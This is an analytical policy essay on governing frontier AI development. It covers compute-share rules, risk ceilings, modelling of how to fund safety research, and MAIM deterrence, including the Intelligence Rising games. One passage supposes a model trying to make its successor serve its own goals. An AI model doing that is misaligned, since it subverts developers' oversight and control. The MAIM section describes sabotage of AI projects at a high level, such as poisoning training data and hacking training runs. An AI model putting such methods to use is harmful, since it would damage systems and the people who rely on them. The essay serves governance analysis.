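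One reader of the blog objected that capability would build up inside companies without real-world feedback on how well the models behave. This is only partly convincing, because companies could still release new models to customers. The reader also objected that training has no clear end, which is harder to answer because companies keep adjusting models after release. If every adjustment restarts the nine months, a company that repairs a fault has to stop using the model for research, but if adjustments don't count, it can use a much better version without another wait.

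Auditors would also have to decide whether each task a model performs counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

Minimum shares and waiting periods limit the speed of development, which is only a rough guide to its danger. The AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits the danger itself, if a government could run it well. Several independent assessors with deep access to each company would estimate the chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep the average below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month.

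If three companies each run an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of getting through one month is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 percent. The chance of getting through 17 months is 0.97¹⁷, or about 60 percent, so the total chance of catastrophe is about 40 percent. This is roughly what the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

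However, a monthly ceiling does not limit the total risk. If caution stretched the same development to 30 months, three companies at 1 percent a month would run a total risk of about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, each would have to stay below about 0.57 percent a month. Gan points out that a regulator could instead limit the total directly by setting a risk budget for the whole period.

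Even 1 percent a month is a very high risk. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month works out to about 14,000 times that per hour. The risk the AI Futures Project has in mind is the permanent loss of human control, perhaps even extinction. The group nevertheless thinks companies might struggle to get below 1 percent a month.

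The ceiling's main advantage is that it rewards precautions other than going slowly. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor serve the model's own goals. Under the 70/25/5 rule, the company could keep using that model as long as it met the required compute shares. Under a ceiling, the assessors would raise their estimate until the company withdrew the model or found a reliable safeguard. The company would also have a reason to choose a slower or more expensive design whose reasoning people can follow.

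The estimates are the weak point of a ceiling. METR already publishes assessments of AI companies, but they don't include the numerical probabilities that a ceiling requires. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could press them for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Such favouritism would be easier to expose with compute shares, because outsiders could compare the records with the rule. A monthly ceiling also gives companies little reason to fund safety research that will take years to produce results.

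### Projected effects

Gan compares the rules by setting each to delay development by at most a year, and then repeats the comparison under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and the danger that remains after the takeoff period. The results translate into these chances of catastrophe:

| Rule | Main scenario | Range across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 4–60% |
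| Pause with all compute for customers | 63% | 58–69% |
| Older models only | 68% | 39–87% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 1% to over 99% |

The ceiling does poorly in the main scenario partly because Gan's simulated company does not prepare. It develops at full speed until it reaches the limit, 1.6 percent a month in this case, and then slows down with a dangerous model already in use. If safety research is unproductive, it stays in that position for a long time.

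In another of Gan's simulations, a company that plans ahead does far better, lowering the chance of catastrophe to 2 percent. It uses all its compute for safety research in the first year. By then it owns so many more chips that an eighth of them can match the original pace of development, and it gives the rest to safety. But customers receive nothing for 30 months, which no company could survive without outside money, so a real company would need a less extreme version.

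Minimum shares reduce the danger in all ten versions, while the ceiling increases it in several. Minimum shares also delay development by a predictable amount, which matters if a government can delay only about a year before a rival catches up. A government that doesn't yet know how productive safety research is would therefore do better to start with minimum shares and add a ceiling once assessors can support their estimates with evidence.

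## Choosing who pays for more safety research

Extra safety research needs chips, and a company can't quickly buy all the chips it wants. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic told investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive", and some of its supply contracts run for 20 years. A tax could pay for more safety research, but in the short run a publicly funded project would compete for the same chips. Most of the extra compute for safety will therefore have to be diverted from serving customers or from capability research.

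Compute for more safety research could come from capability research, which creates the danger, or from serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan finds that the better source depends largely on how much customers would gain if development finished sooner. In Gan's main scenario the compute should come from serving customers, but Anthropic's accounts point towards taking it from capability research.

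### The model

A company gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers, so x + s + i = 1. Without regulation, x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and i is 45 percent. Total compute, K, doubles every six months, which matches Anthropic's recent growth. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the company's spending on compute quadruples annually. OpenAI's compute spending only triples each year.

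Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It rises at this speed:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here xK is the compute used for capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability F. Gan lets φ rise tenfold over the takeoff period because better models speed up the work on their successors. The exponent ε, called the elasticity, measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, the square-root assumption used in the earlier estimates.

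If the company halves its research share, its speed falls to √0.5, or about 71 percent, of the original. With a fixed stock of chips, the takeoff period would then last 25.5 months instead of 18. But the stock is growing, so the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. It finishes after 22.1 months, 4.1 months later than it would have without the cut.

Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the hazard from every later model. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn from watching models in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute used for safety research. At a share of 5 percent, the company learns enough to halve the hazard about every eight months, and at 15 percent, about every six months. Gan calculates in a companion paper that halving the hazard would take 2.9 months even if all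 compute went to safety research.

Customers' services are worth the square root of the compute that serves them multiplied by the quality of the models, which also rises tenfold. Four times the compute makes customers twice as well off. A regulator sets a service budget, the most that customers may lose compared with no regulation. In the main scenario, it is 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The regulator also sets a deadline, so that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late.

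If the company cuts customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent for the whole takeoff period, their services fall to √(35.2/45), or 88.5 percent, of the original level, which uses up the budget. Safety research gains the 9.8 points, raising its share to 14.8 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent, and every new model still arrives on its original date.

### What each source costs

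Suppose this company moves one more percentage point of its compute into safety research. Taking that compute from customers again leaves capability dates unchanged, but taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days.

The delay gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, the extra learning matters about five times as much as the extra exposure, so a point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

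But the delay also costs customers something. They wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will release when it ends. Their loss depends on whether they could use those chips. These figures follow from Gan's results:

| Source of one more point of safety compute | Fall in chance of catastrophe | Services customers lose | Fall per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
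| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.1 points |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the released chips | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 1.7 points | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Customers are the cheaper source if they could use all the released chips, and capability research is cheaper if they could use none.

### The 63.5 percent threshold

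When the takeoff period ends, the company in the model no longer needs capability research. If customers can use all the chips this frees, their share rises from 35.2 to 95 percent, and the other 5 percent stays in safety research. This raises the value of their services by 64 percent, since √(95/35.2) is 1.64, and each month of delay postpones that gain by a month. If customers could never use more than 45 percent, the value would rise by only 13 percent, and they would lose much less from a delay.

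Taking extra safety compute from customers sacrifices as much as taking it from capability research when the jump is worth about 34 percent. That happens when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period. If they can use more, taking the compute from customers sacrifices less, and if they can use less, taking it from capability research does.

Nobody can observe this share in advance, and Anthropic's prospectus gives mixed evidence about it. The prospectus describes the company's compute as one fungible pool, which suggests that customers could use most of the released chips, but it also warns that the company might be left with unsuitable infrastructure, which suggests that they could not.

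Customers may need time before they can use more AI, for instance because businesses have to reorganise their work. Finishing early would then release chips before customers were ready. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source if customers would need more than about 53 months from the start of the takeoff period to be able to use all the compute. If their use instead starts to grow only once the takeoff period ends, the result reverses, because a delay then postpones the whole expansion and customers lose even more from it.

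### Spending the safety compute early

A company can get more safety from the same service budget by spending it early. The best rule that changes the shares only once gives safety research 25.8 percent of compute and customers 24.2 percent until capability is 30 percent of the way to the endpoint. The company then returns to its original shares. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 52 percent, compared with 58 percent when the shares stay constant.

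With twelve stages, safety research starts with more than a third of compute, and its share falls at each stage until it is back at 5 percent by the halfway point. Capability research keeps half the compute throughout. Under this rule, the chance of catastrophe is 51 percent if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and 14 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent.

"Early" covers most of the takeoff period, because capability rises slowly at first. At full speed, the company takes about 12 of the 18 months to cover the first 30 percent of the range, and about 15 to cover the first half.

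Safety research is more valuable early because it protects against more of the danger. What researchers learn in the first month lowers all the later hazard. By the halfway point a quarter of the hazard has passed, so research done then can lower only the remaining three quarters. Customers also lose less when the research is done early. By Gan's formula, a given share of compute is worth about eight and a half times as much to them in the last month as in the first, because the company has eight times as many chips by then and its models are ten times as good.

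Part of the advantage of starting early comes from a debatable assumption. Gan measures safety effort as a share of compute, so researchers learn no more from 5 percent of a large stock of chips than from 5 percent of a small one. If they learned more from extra chips, waiting would look better. If the learning that needs compute rose with the square root of the number of chips, growth in compute would favour neither early nor late spending, though the other reasons for starting early would remain.

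Gan also assumes that better models speed up capability research but not safety research. The AI Futures Project expects the strongest models to be useful for alignment, which is a reason to save some compute for later. But Gan finds that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the takeoff period before its share should rise relative to customers' share, and even that might not be enough. The argument for starting early is therefore fairly strong, unless AI becomes far better at safety research near the end.

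A 51 percent chance of catastrophe is much worse than the 16 percent that Gan found for minimum shares with a year's delay. The main difference is how much customers give up. By this model's formulas, they would lose about 0.4 percent of five years of services under the 11.5 percent budget, and more than ten times as much under the year-long delay, because they would wait much longer for the best models.

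### Why a larger budget favours cutting capability research

As customers lose compute, each remaining chip becomes more valuable to them. If the service budget rises to 30 percent, customers keep 22 percent of compute, and taking another chip from them hurts about 43 percent more than when they had 45 percent. The loss from slowing capability research doesn't rise in the same way.

The threshold therefore rises with the budget. It reaches 95 percent when the budget is about 30 percent, and above that, capability research is the cheaper source of additional safety compute even if customers could use every chip it releases. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under Gan's best twelve-stage rules:

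| Service budget | Only customers pay | Research may also pay; customers can use all released chips | Research may also pay; customers can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

With the small budget, cutting capability research adds almost no safety, so a company could accept the 11.5 percent loss of services and leave capability research alone. With the largest budget, a regulator who refused to cut capability research would leave the risk 9 to 16 percentage points higher than necessary.

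The cuts to capability research should also come mostly early. An early cut gives safety researchers more time before every later model, and the extra exposure does less harm while models are still weak. With the 34.5 percent budget, if customers can use all the released chips, the best rule cuts capability research only in the first 15 percent of the capability range and delays each milestone by about a month at most.

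### How much depends on assumed risks

The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a good risk assessment system could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction and works out from this how productive safety research must be.

The results depend on that choice. The best customer-funded rule leaves a 58 percent chance of catastrophe, rather than 51 percent, if the pause would reduce the risk only to 50 percent, and a 43 percent chance if the pause would reduce it to 30 percent. In a harsher test, Gan keeps the underlying danger the same but makes safety research only a quarter as productive. The full-speed risk then rises to 98 percent, and a customer-funded rule with constant shares lowers it only to 97 percent.

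The main scenario also leaves out any danger after the takeoff period. If the final models remained dangerous, and their hazard fell only as safety knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe would be above 99 percent with or without the constant-share rule. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore depends on one set of judgements and shouldn't serve as a forecast.

The choice between taking resources from customers and taking them from capability research is less sensitive to the size of the risk. The threshold stays at 63.5 percent whether the full-speed risk is 5 percent or 90 percent, because a higher risk raises the value of both sources in the same proportion. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on which source to use.

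They do need to agree roughly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, delay would mainly prolong exposure to dangerous models. Customers would then be the better source of resources for safety research, even if they could use none of the released chips.

The contrast between the two sources is also less clear if safety work advances capability. Suppose a fifth of safety compute has the same effect as capability research. If customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share from 5 to 14.5 percent, the takeoff period ends about six days early. The chance of catastrophe rises slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent, whereas a regulator who knew about the effect could have lowered it to about 53 percent within the same budget.

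### One company and a silent rival

Gan models a single company that obeys its regulator. The rival appears only through the 12-month deadline, so it never speeds up, slows down or copies anything. This limitation matters more for cuts to capability research than for customer-funded safety, which delays no model and so gives the rival no time to catch up. Cutting capability research does cause a delay, and the calculation leaves out how the rival might respond to it.

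However, Gan also leaves out the effect of lost revenue on the company's compute, which it assumes grows at the same rate whatever the company does. Real companies pay for chips partly with revenue, so serving customers less to do more safety research could leave them with fewer chips for that research the following year.

Higher prices might make up some of the lost revenue, because the remaining service would be scarcer. Gan measures the value of services, not money, so the results don't show whether customers would pay through higher prices or shareholders through lower profits.

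### Why Anthropic's accounts change the answer

In Gan's main scenario, half of all compute goes to capability research. Anthropic appears to use a larger share, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers.

Gan finds that if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it for safety research sacrifices less than taking it from elsewhere, even when customers could use every chip capability research releases. This figure is separate from the 63.5 percent threshold, which is the share of compute customers could use after the takeoff period.

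Taking compute from research causes less delay when research has a larger share. Taking one point from a 50 percent share cuts research compute by 2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for a 73 percent share. A larger research share also leaves customers with less compute to give up. The 11.5 percent service budget frees 9.8 points for safety research if customers start with 45 percent of compute, but only 5.9 points if they start with 27 percent.

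Anthropic's description of its priorities supports this conclusion. It told investors that it is "first and foremost a research lab", and Gan infers that it turns away some paying work to keep chips for research, partly to stay ahead of rivals. If so, a regulator who cared about catastrophe as well as profit would have good reason to cut research before rationing customers further.

The accounts don't show which source is cheaper, because the 73 percent covers more than capability research, whose own share could be below 64 percent. The equivalent minimum for 2025 was 62 percent, just below the point where the answer changes, and OpenAI's research share that year was only about half. The cheaper source may therefore differ between companies and from year to year.

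The answer also depends on how quickly the value of extra compute falls as customers get more of it. A fast fall favours cutting capability research, because compute that customers lose while they have little is worth much more to them than compute they gain once they have plenty. When Gan replaces the square root with a fourth root, the threshold rises to 240 percent, and cutting capability research sacrifices less however much compute customers can use. With an exponent of three quarters, the value falls more slowly, the threshold drops to 43 percent, and taking compute from customers sacrifices less in both cases.

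Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues of how customers respond to AI prices. These suggest that the value falls even faster than under a fourth root, but they cover only the short run, and customers may find new uses for cheap AI given more time.

Capability research is also the better source if safety depends more on researchers' time than on chips. When nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, the threshold is 116 percent. Extra chips then add little, while slowing capability research gives the rest of the safety work more time. This may be realistic, since much useful safety research needs few chips.

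The evidence favours taking extra safety compute from capability research, at least at Anthropic. But a company in a race has reason to do the opposite. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own and that the rest of the industry must join in. A month after filing it, Anthropic postponed training its next model, but only by about six weeks.

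If a regulator sets only a minimum for safety research, a racing company can meet it by spending less on serving customers. For the resources to come from capability research instead, the regulator also has to cap that research directly or protect customers' share, as the 70/25/5 rule does.

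## Deciding what deterrence can and cannot replace

A rule on compute shares binds only the companies in one bloc. A government that slows its own companies for the sake of safety needs another way to restrain its rival, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could be one. If a state tries to dominate the world through AI, they expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that foresees this has less reason to try. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

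Under MAD, a state deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM it sabotages a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if nobody could identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project is itself the deterrent.

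### What the threat requires

A state that relies on MAIM has to detect a rival's project, make clear what it will not tolerate, be able to disrupt the project, and keep the resulting conflict under control.

Large AI projects are currently fairly easy to detect. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of chips in enormous data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies so lax that a capable intelligence service could find out what they are doing. It is harder to tell whether a data centre is part of a bid for dominance or only answers customers' questions.

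Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Human researchers would still be allowed to use AI to help them. This is a natural place for the limit because a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. People would also supervise AI research least during a recursion, so that is when they could most easily lose control of it.

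A state can disrupt a rival's AI project in increasingly severe ways. It begins by spying. It may then turn to covert sabotage, such as recruiting an insider to corrupt the training data or hacking a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, it can openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or power, and after that it can fire missiles at the building. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts energy infrastructure among the possible targets. The final step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

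To control escalation, rivals need to understand this ladder in advance, so that a government whose data centre loses its cooling system sees the failure as a warning about one project rather than the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer civilians.

### How strong the threat has to be

Suppose that a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state, and that a sabotaged bid leaves it 10 worse off. Its rival detects 80 percent of such bids and can stop 80 percent of those it detects, so it stops 64 percent overall. The bid is then worth 0.36 × 100 − 0.64 × 10, or about 30, and the state goes ahead. To deter it, the rival would have to stop about 91 percent of bids. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is hard to deter a state from seeking a very large prize.

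Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a similar objection. A state that gives up its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed the programme, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even when it doesn't deter. It slows the project and forces the state to spend money on protection instead of research. If the state carries on regardless, its rivals at least learn what it intends. This answers the charge that MAIM would be useless, but it means that rivals might have to carry out the sabotage, which risks war.

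Threats work much better when they come with an offer. If the state in the example could expect a secure 40 from an agreement to share the benefits of AI, it would prefer the agreement to a bid worth 30, and its rival would need to stop only about 55 percent of bids. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such agreements, since wary governments won't accept limits that nobody can enforce. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is a precedent. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other.

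### Three aims and no budget rule

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping AI that could help to make weapons away from terrorists and other hostile groups. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their model weights, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. To stay competitive, a state would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and would make more of its own chips so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off its supply.

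Deterrence can work against a superpower because it has data centres that a rival can threaten. A terrorist group with a stolen model may have nothing worth sabotaging, so a state has to keep the model out of its hands. Competitiveness supports both deterrence and nonproliferation, because a state that falls far behind will struggle to understand or disrupt its rival's projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no rule for dividing money between the three. A finance minister with an extra billion dollars would find many good uses for it in their strategy but no way to rank them against each other or against safety research.

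The worked example suggests, as a partial rule, that a state needs enough deterrence to change its rival's decision and gains much less from anything beyond that. If the rival is offered a secure 40, raising the chance of stopping a bid from 50 to 60 percent is enough to keep it from bidding. Raising the chance further, to 90 percent, only adds a margin for error. Some margin is sensible, since no government knows how much its rival values the prize. But safety research has no such stopping point short of removing the danger, so a deterrence budget should probably level off earlier than a safety budget.

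### What a deterrence budget buys

Some of the things a state would buy for deterrence also make AI safer:

| Item | Use in deterrence | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on rival projects | Detects a bid for dominance and prevents false alarms | Useful, since a state that overestimates its rival will race harder than it needs to |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Makes the threat credible | Could stop a dangerous project abroad; does nothing about dangers at home |
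| Security for model weights and research | Stops a rival from stealing the lead | Large, because it also keeps dangerous models from criminals |
| Data centres that can survive an attack | Protects the state's own projects | Small, and it may look like preparation for a bid |
| Communication with the rival | Explains limits and the meaning of an attack | Large, because the same officials can pass on warnings about accidents |
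| Inspection tools | Show that a data centre is serving customers | Large, because inspectors could also use them to check a safety agreement |

Communication is probably the best value in the table, because it costs little and uses almost no compute. Cyberattack capability contributes least to safety, but a bloc can't carry out its threat without it.

The security items conflict. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A national deterrence strategy ranked first in importance, but it would aim to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Under MAIM, the possibility of sabotage keeps the peace. A government that followed both recommendations would be trying to make its data centres safe from its rival while assuring the rival that they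 remained vulnerable.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that a sabotage regime needs security strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists out, but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Protecting model weights therefore serves commerce, safety and deterrence together only up to a point. Beyond that point, better security keeps a rival from seeing the other bloc's progress, and the rival may then assume the worst.

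Existing weapons may also need more of the budget. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has advanced by a century. The last of twelve planned American nuclear missile submarines would then enter service facing sensors fifty years ahead of those expected at the end of its working life. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy can't find them, so a government that faced such sensors might have to spend heavily on replacing that protection before it spent anything on the ability to threaten AI projects.

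### Seeing a rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Arnold points out that monitoring chips and data centres reveals little about better algorithms. DeepSeek's cheaply trained model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast for spies to report in time and spread across many laboratories. Spying can itself cause a crisis, since an agent who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

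False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is bidding for dominance. Suppose also that a state's intelligence service detects 90 percent of real bids but raises the alarm in 10 percent of the years when there is no bid. About two out of three alarms would be false. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, fewer than one in five would be. A state that already has the means to attack may therefore gain more from better inspections than from another weapon.

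Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that frightened governments would be even more likely to attack by mistake without agreed limits or inspections. The reply is fair and supports spending on the inspections they recommend, but it is incomplete. A government that has prepared its cyberattacks and told its generals to watch for a recursion can act on a false alarm much faster than one that has not.

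### Vague limits

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* attributes the success of mutual assured destruction partly to a clear red line, since everybody would know that a nuclear attack had taken place. AI offers no such event. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis also complains about unclear limits. He thinks that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond.

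Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would take months or years in most projections, and that deterrence has never needed exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Courts also apply inexact standards such as "reasonable". Governments could start with a rough limit and clarify it as they talked.

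The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is sudden and visible while the automation of AI research is gradual. Anthropic estimates that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. If that share rose to 60 percent and then to 95, no particular week would mark the start of a recursion, and each step would look like ordinary commercial progress. A rival that let one step pass would find it hard to justify an attack over the next. A usable limit would probably have to specify something inspectors could count, such as the share of compute that runs research without human approval.

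### Hardened and scattered data centres

A state could try to escape the threat by burying its data centres or spreading its training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and costly. The largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, and a state that diverted money to concrete and guards would fall behind in the research it was trying to protect. It would also have to protect its companies' secrets and its chip supply, which rivals could block for months or years.

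This reply is convincing for the next few years, which is nearly all Hendrycks and Khoja need, since they want MAIM to hold only until states can build something easier to verify. The reply would fail if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips. Barnett and Scher accept that projects are probably visible and vulnerable today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

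### The danger of war

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, because it threatens everyone else's survival, and that sabotaging its project is therefore self-defence. They also expect some states to consider war whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer an outright attack if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

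Even if sabotage were justified, that would not make it safe. The target state may sincerely believe that it was building AI for medicine or its own defence, and it will decide how to respond based on its own view. Who the aggressor is matters less than whether each government understands beforehand how the other would see an attack. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found no consensus on what stability with powerful AI would require, so governments probably won't reach that understanding soon.

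### How mutual threats could slow both sides

In a race, a state that gets ahead wins the prize, so both sides hurry. Under a credible threat of sabotage, a state that gets visibly ahead invites an attack, so both have a reason to hold back. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which AI develops slowly because each state expects rivals to interfere if it moves too fast. They compare this "Threat of Sabotage" with three alternatives:

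| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad values or regimes locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International agreement to halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Two researchers whose institute favours a halt judge that mutual sabotage carries the same high risk of war as a national race, but less risk of losing control of AI. They don't base this on a model or a data set. The lower risk of losing control is still plausible, because the threat of sabotage discourages rivals from racing ahead.

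*Against racing to AGI* adds that cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could make a rival less likely to race. If so, deterrence could replace some of the capability research that governments now justify by fear of falling behind, because a state that could stop a Chinese or American bid for dominance would have less need to achieve dominance first.

But the threat of sabotage slows only the work it covers. Companies could race as fast as before until they were close to a recursion, and a state that feared sabotage in two years might hurry to finish before its rival was ready. Deterrence also does not make permitted projects safe, because a company could lose control of its model without crossing the line agreed under MAIM.

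Extra time is also worth little unless somebody uses it. Gan found that a year's pause reduces the danger far more if the chips used for capability research are moved to safety than if all compute goes to serving customers. A threat of sabotage might produce that year, but most of its value would still depend on the safety budget.

### The Intelligence Rising games

A series of role-playing games suggests that safety research can't replace deterrence either. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

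Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chose two policy actions and divided its research effort between projects, including safety research. It could keep either choice secret. The facilitator then worked out what happened. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deployed it, the ending usually depended partly on a dice roll.

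In "quite a few" games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from deploying this AI. Sometimes the attacker feared an accident because the leader had been careless. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that strong safety efforts "frequently" failed because a trailing state started a conflict, fearing that the leader's power and values would become permanent. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

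Suppose the leader's AI has a 40 percent chance of escaping control and will otherwise let the leader dominate the world. If safety research cuts the chance of escape to 10 percent, the trailing state's chance of being dominated by the leader rises from 60 to 90 percent. If the trailing state thinks domination is almost as bad as catastrophe, the research barely reduces its reason to attack.

In the games, building up cyber power seemed to cause more instability than building up conventional forces, perhaps because players could do it in secret. That secrecy is a problem for MAIM, which relies heavily on cyberattacks, because a capability that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Theft of AI models or research was among the most common events in all the games, and teams that had neglected security often lost their lead near the end.

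Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one usually defected. Companies lectured governments about safety while cutting corners themselves. When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, facilitators almost always offered it a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever accepted. The better endings usually involved coordination between states, and sometimes an earlier pause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome would often require the two sides to guarantee each other's independence, whoever built the AI first.

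### What role-play can support

The games can't show how likely any of this is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many games ended in an attack on a careful leader. The facilitators had completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied mainly on memory for the rest. The same three people designed the game, ran it, ruled on the players' moves and interpreted the results. They also shared their observations with each other over the years, so their three accounts aren't independent evidence.

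The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans with an interest in AI, and they had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. The games may also exaggerate how readily a real government would attack, because a player who starts a war in the last turn doesn't have to live with the consequences.

The games are also a poor test of MAIM. The last one took place about eight months before Hendrycks and colleagues published the idea, so the players had no agreed ladder of responses and no common limit. If anything, they resemble the disorganised race that Hendrycks and Khoja expect without such measures. They show leaders going ahead despite the danger of attack, which is a warning against relying on unspoken threats.

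Role-play is better at showing planners what they have overlooked. A company's safety team would not normally ask how Beijing will view its success, and a general planning to sabotage a data centre might not ask whether the attack would destroy safety research or make the other side rush. In the games, people who knew the subject faced these questions, and some of those playing the losing side decided that an attack was justified. That is enough to support planning safety and deterrence together, because the reasoning behind the attacks makes sense without the games, and joint planning takes very little effort.

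The games are not enough evidence to support any particular division of money. If anything, they support spending on communication and on guarantees that a rival could believe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such guarantees would need unprecedented access to the most sensitive AI projects. Researchers could test this better by running the same scenario many times with different players, giving the leader the same safety budget each time and varying only whether the trailing state had such a guarantee. Comparing the number of attacks in each group would begin to show how much difference the guarantee made.

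## Handling AI that is both commercial and military

Defence agencies buy much of their AI from companies that sell nearly the same models to the public. The company records the cost of training a model as commercial research, and the Pentagon records what it pays for access as defence spending. Adding the two figures counts some of the money twice, because the Pentagon's payment helps the company recover the training cost.

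Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion training a model, $400 million serving civilian customers, $60 million serving the military, and $20 million adapting the model for military use. The Pentagon pays it $150 million. Adding the Pentagon's payment to the company's spending gives $1.63 billion, but the chips and staff cost only $1.48 billion. Counting what the company spends, but not what its customers pay it, avoids this error.

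It is harder to say how much of the $1.48 billion is military. The numbers in the example support three answers:

| Question | Military AI spending |
|---|---|
| What did the defence budget pay? | $150 million |
| What would the company have saved without the military customer? | $80 million |
| What is the military's share if it bears training costs in proportion to its use? | $210 million |

The $80 million is the most useful figure for dividing resources, because the bloc could spend it on something else if the military work stopped. The company would have trained the model anyway, so clear accounts would list training separately as a shared cost and charge only the extra costs to defence.

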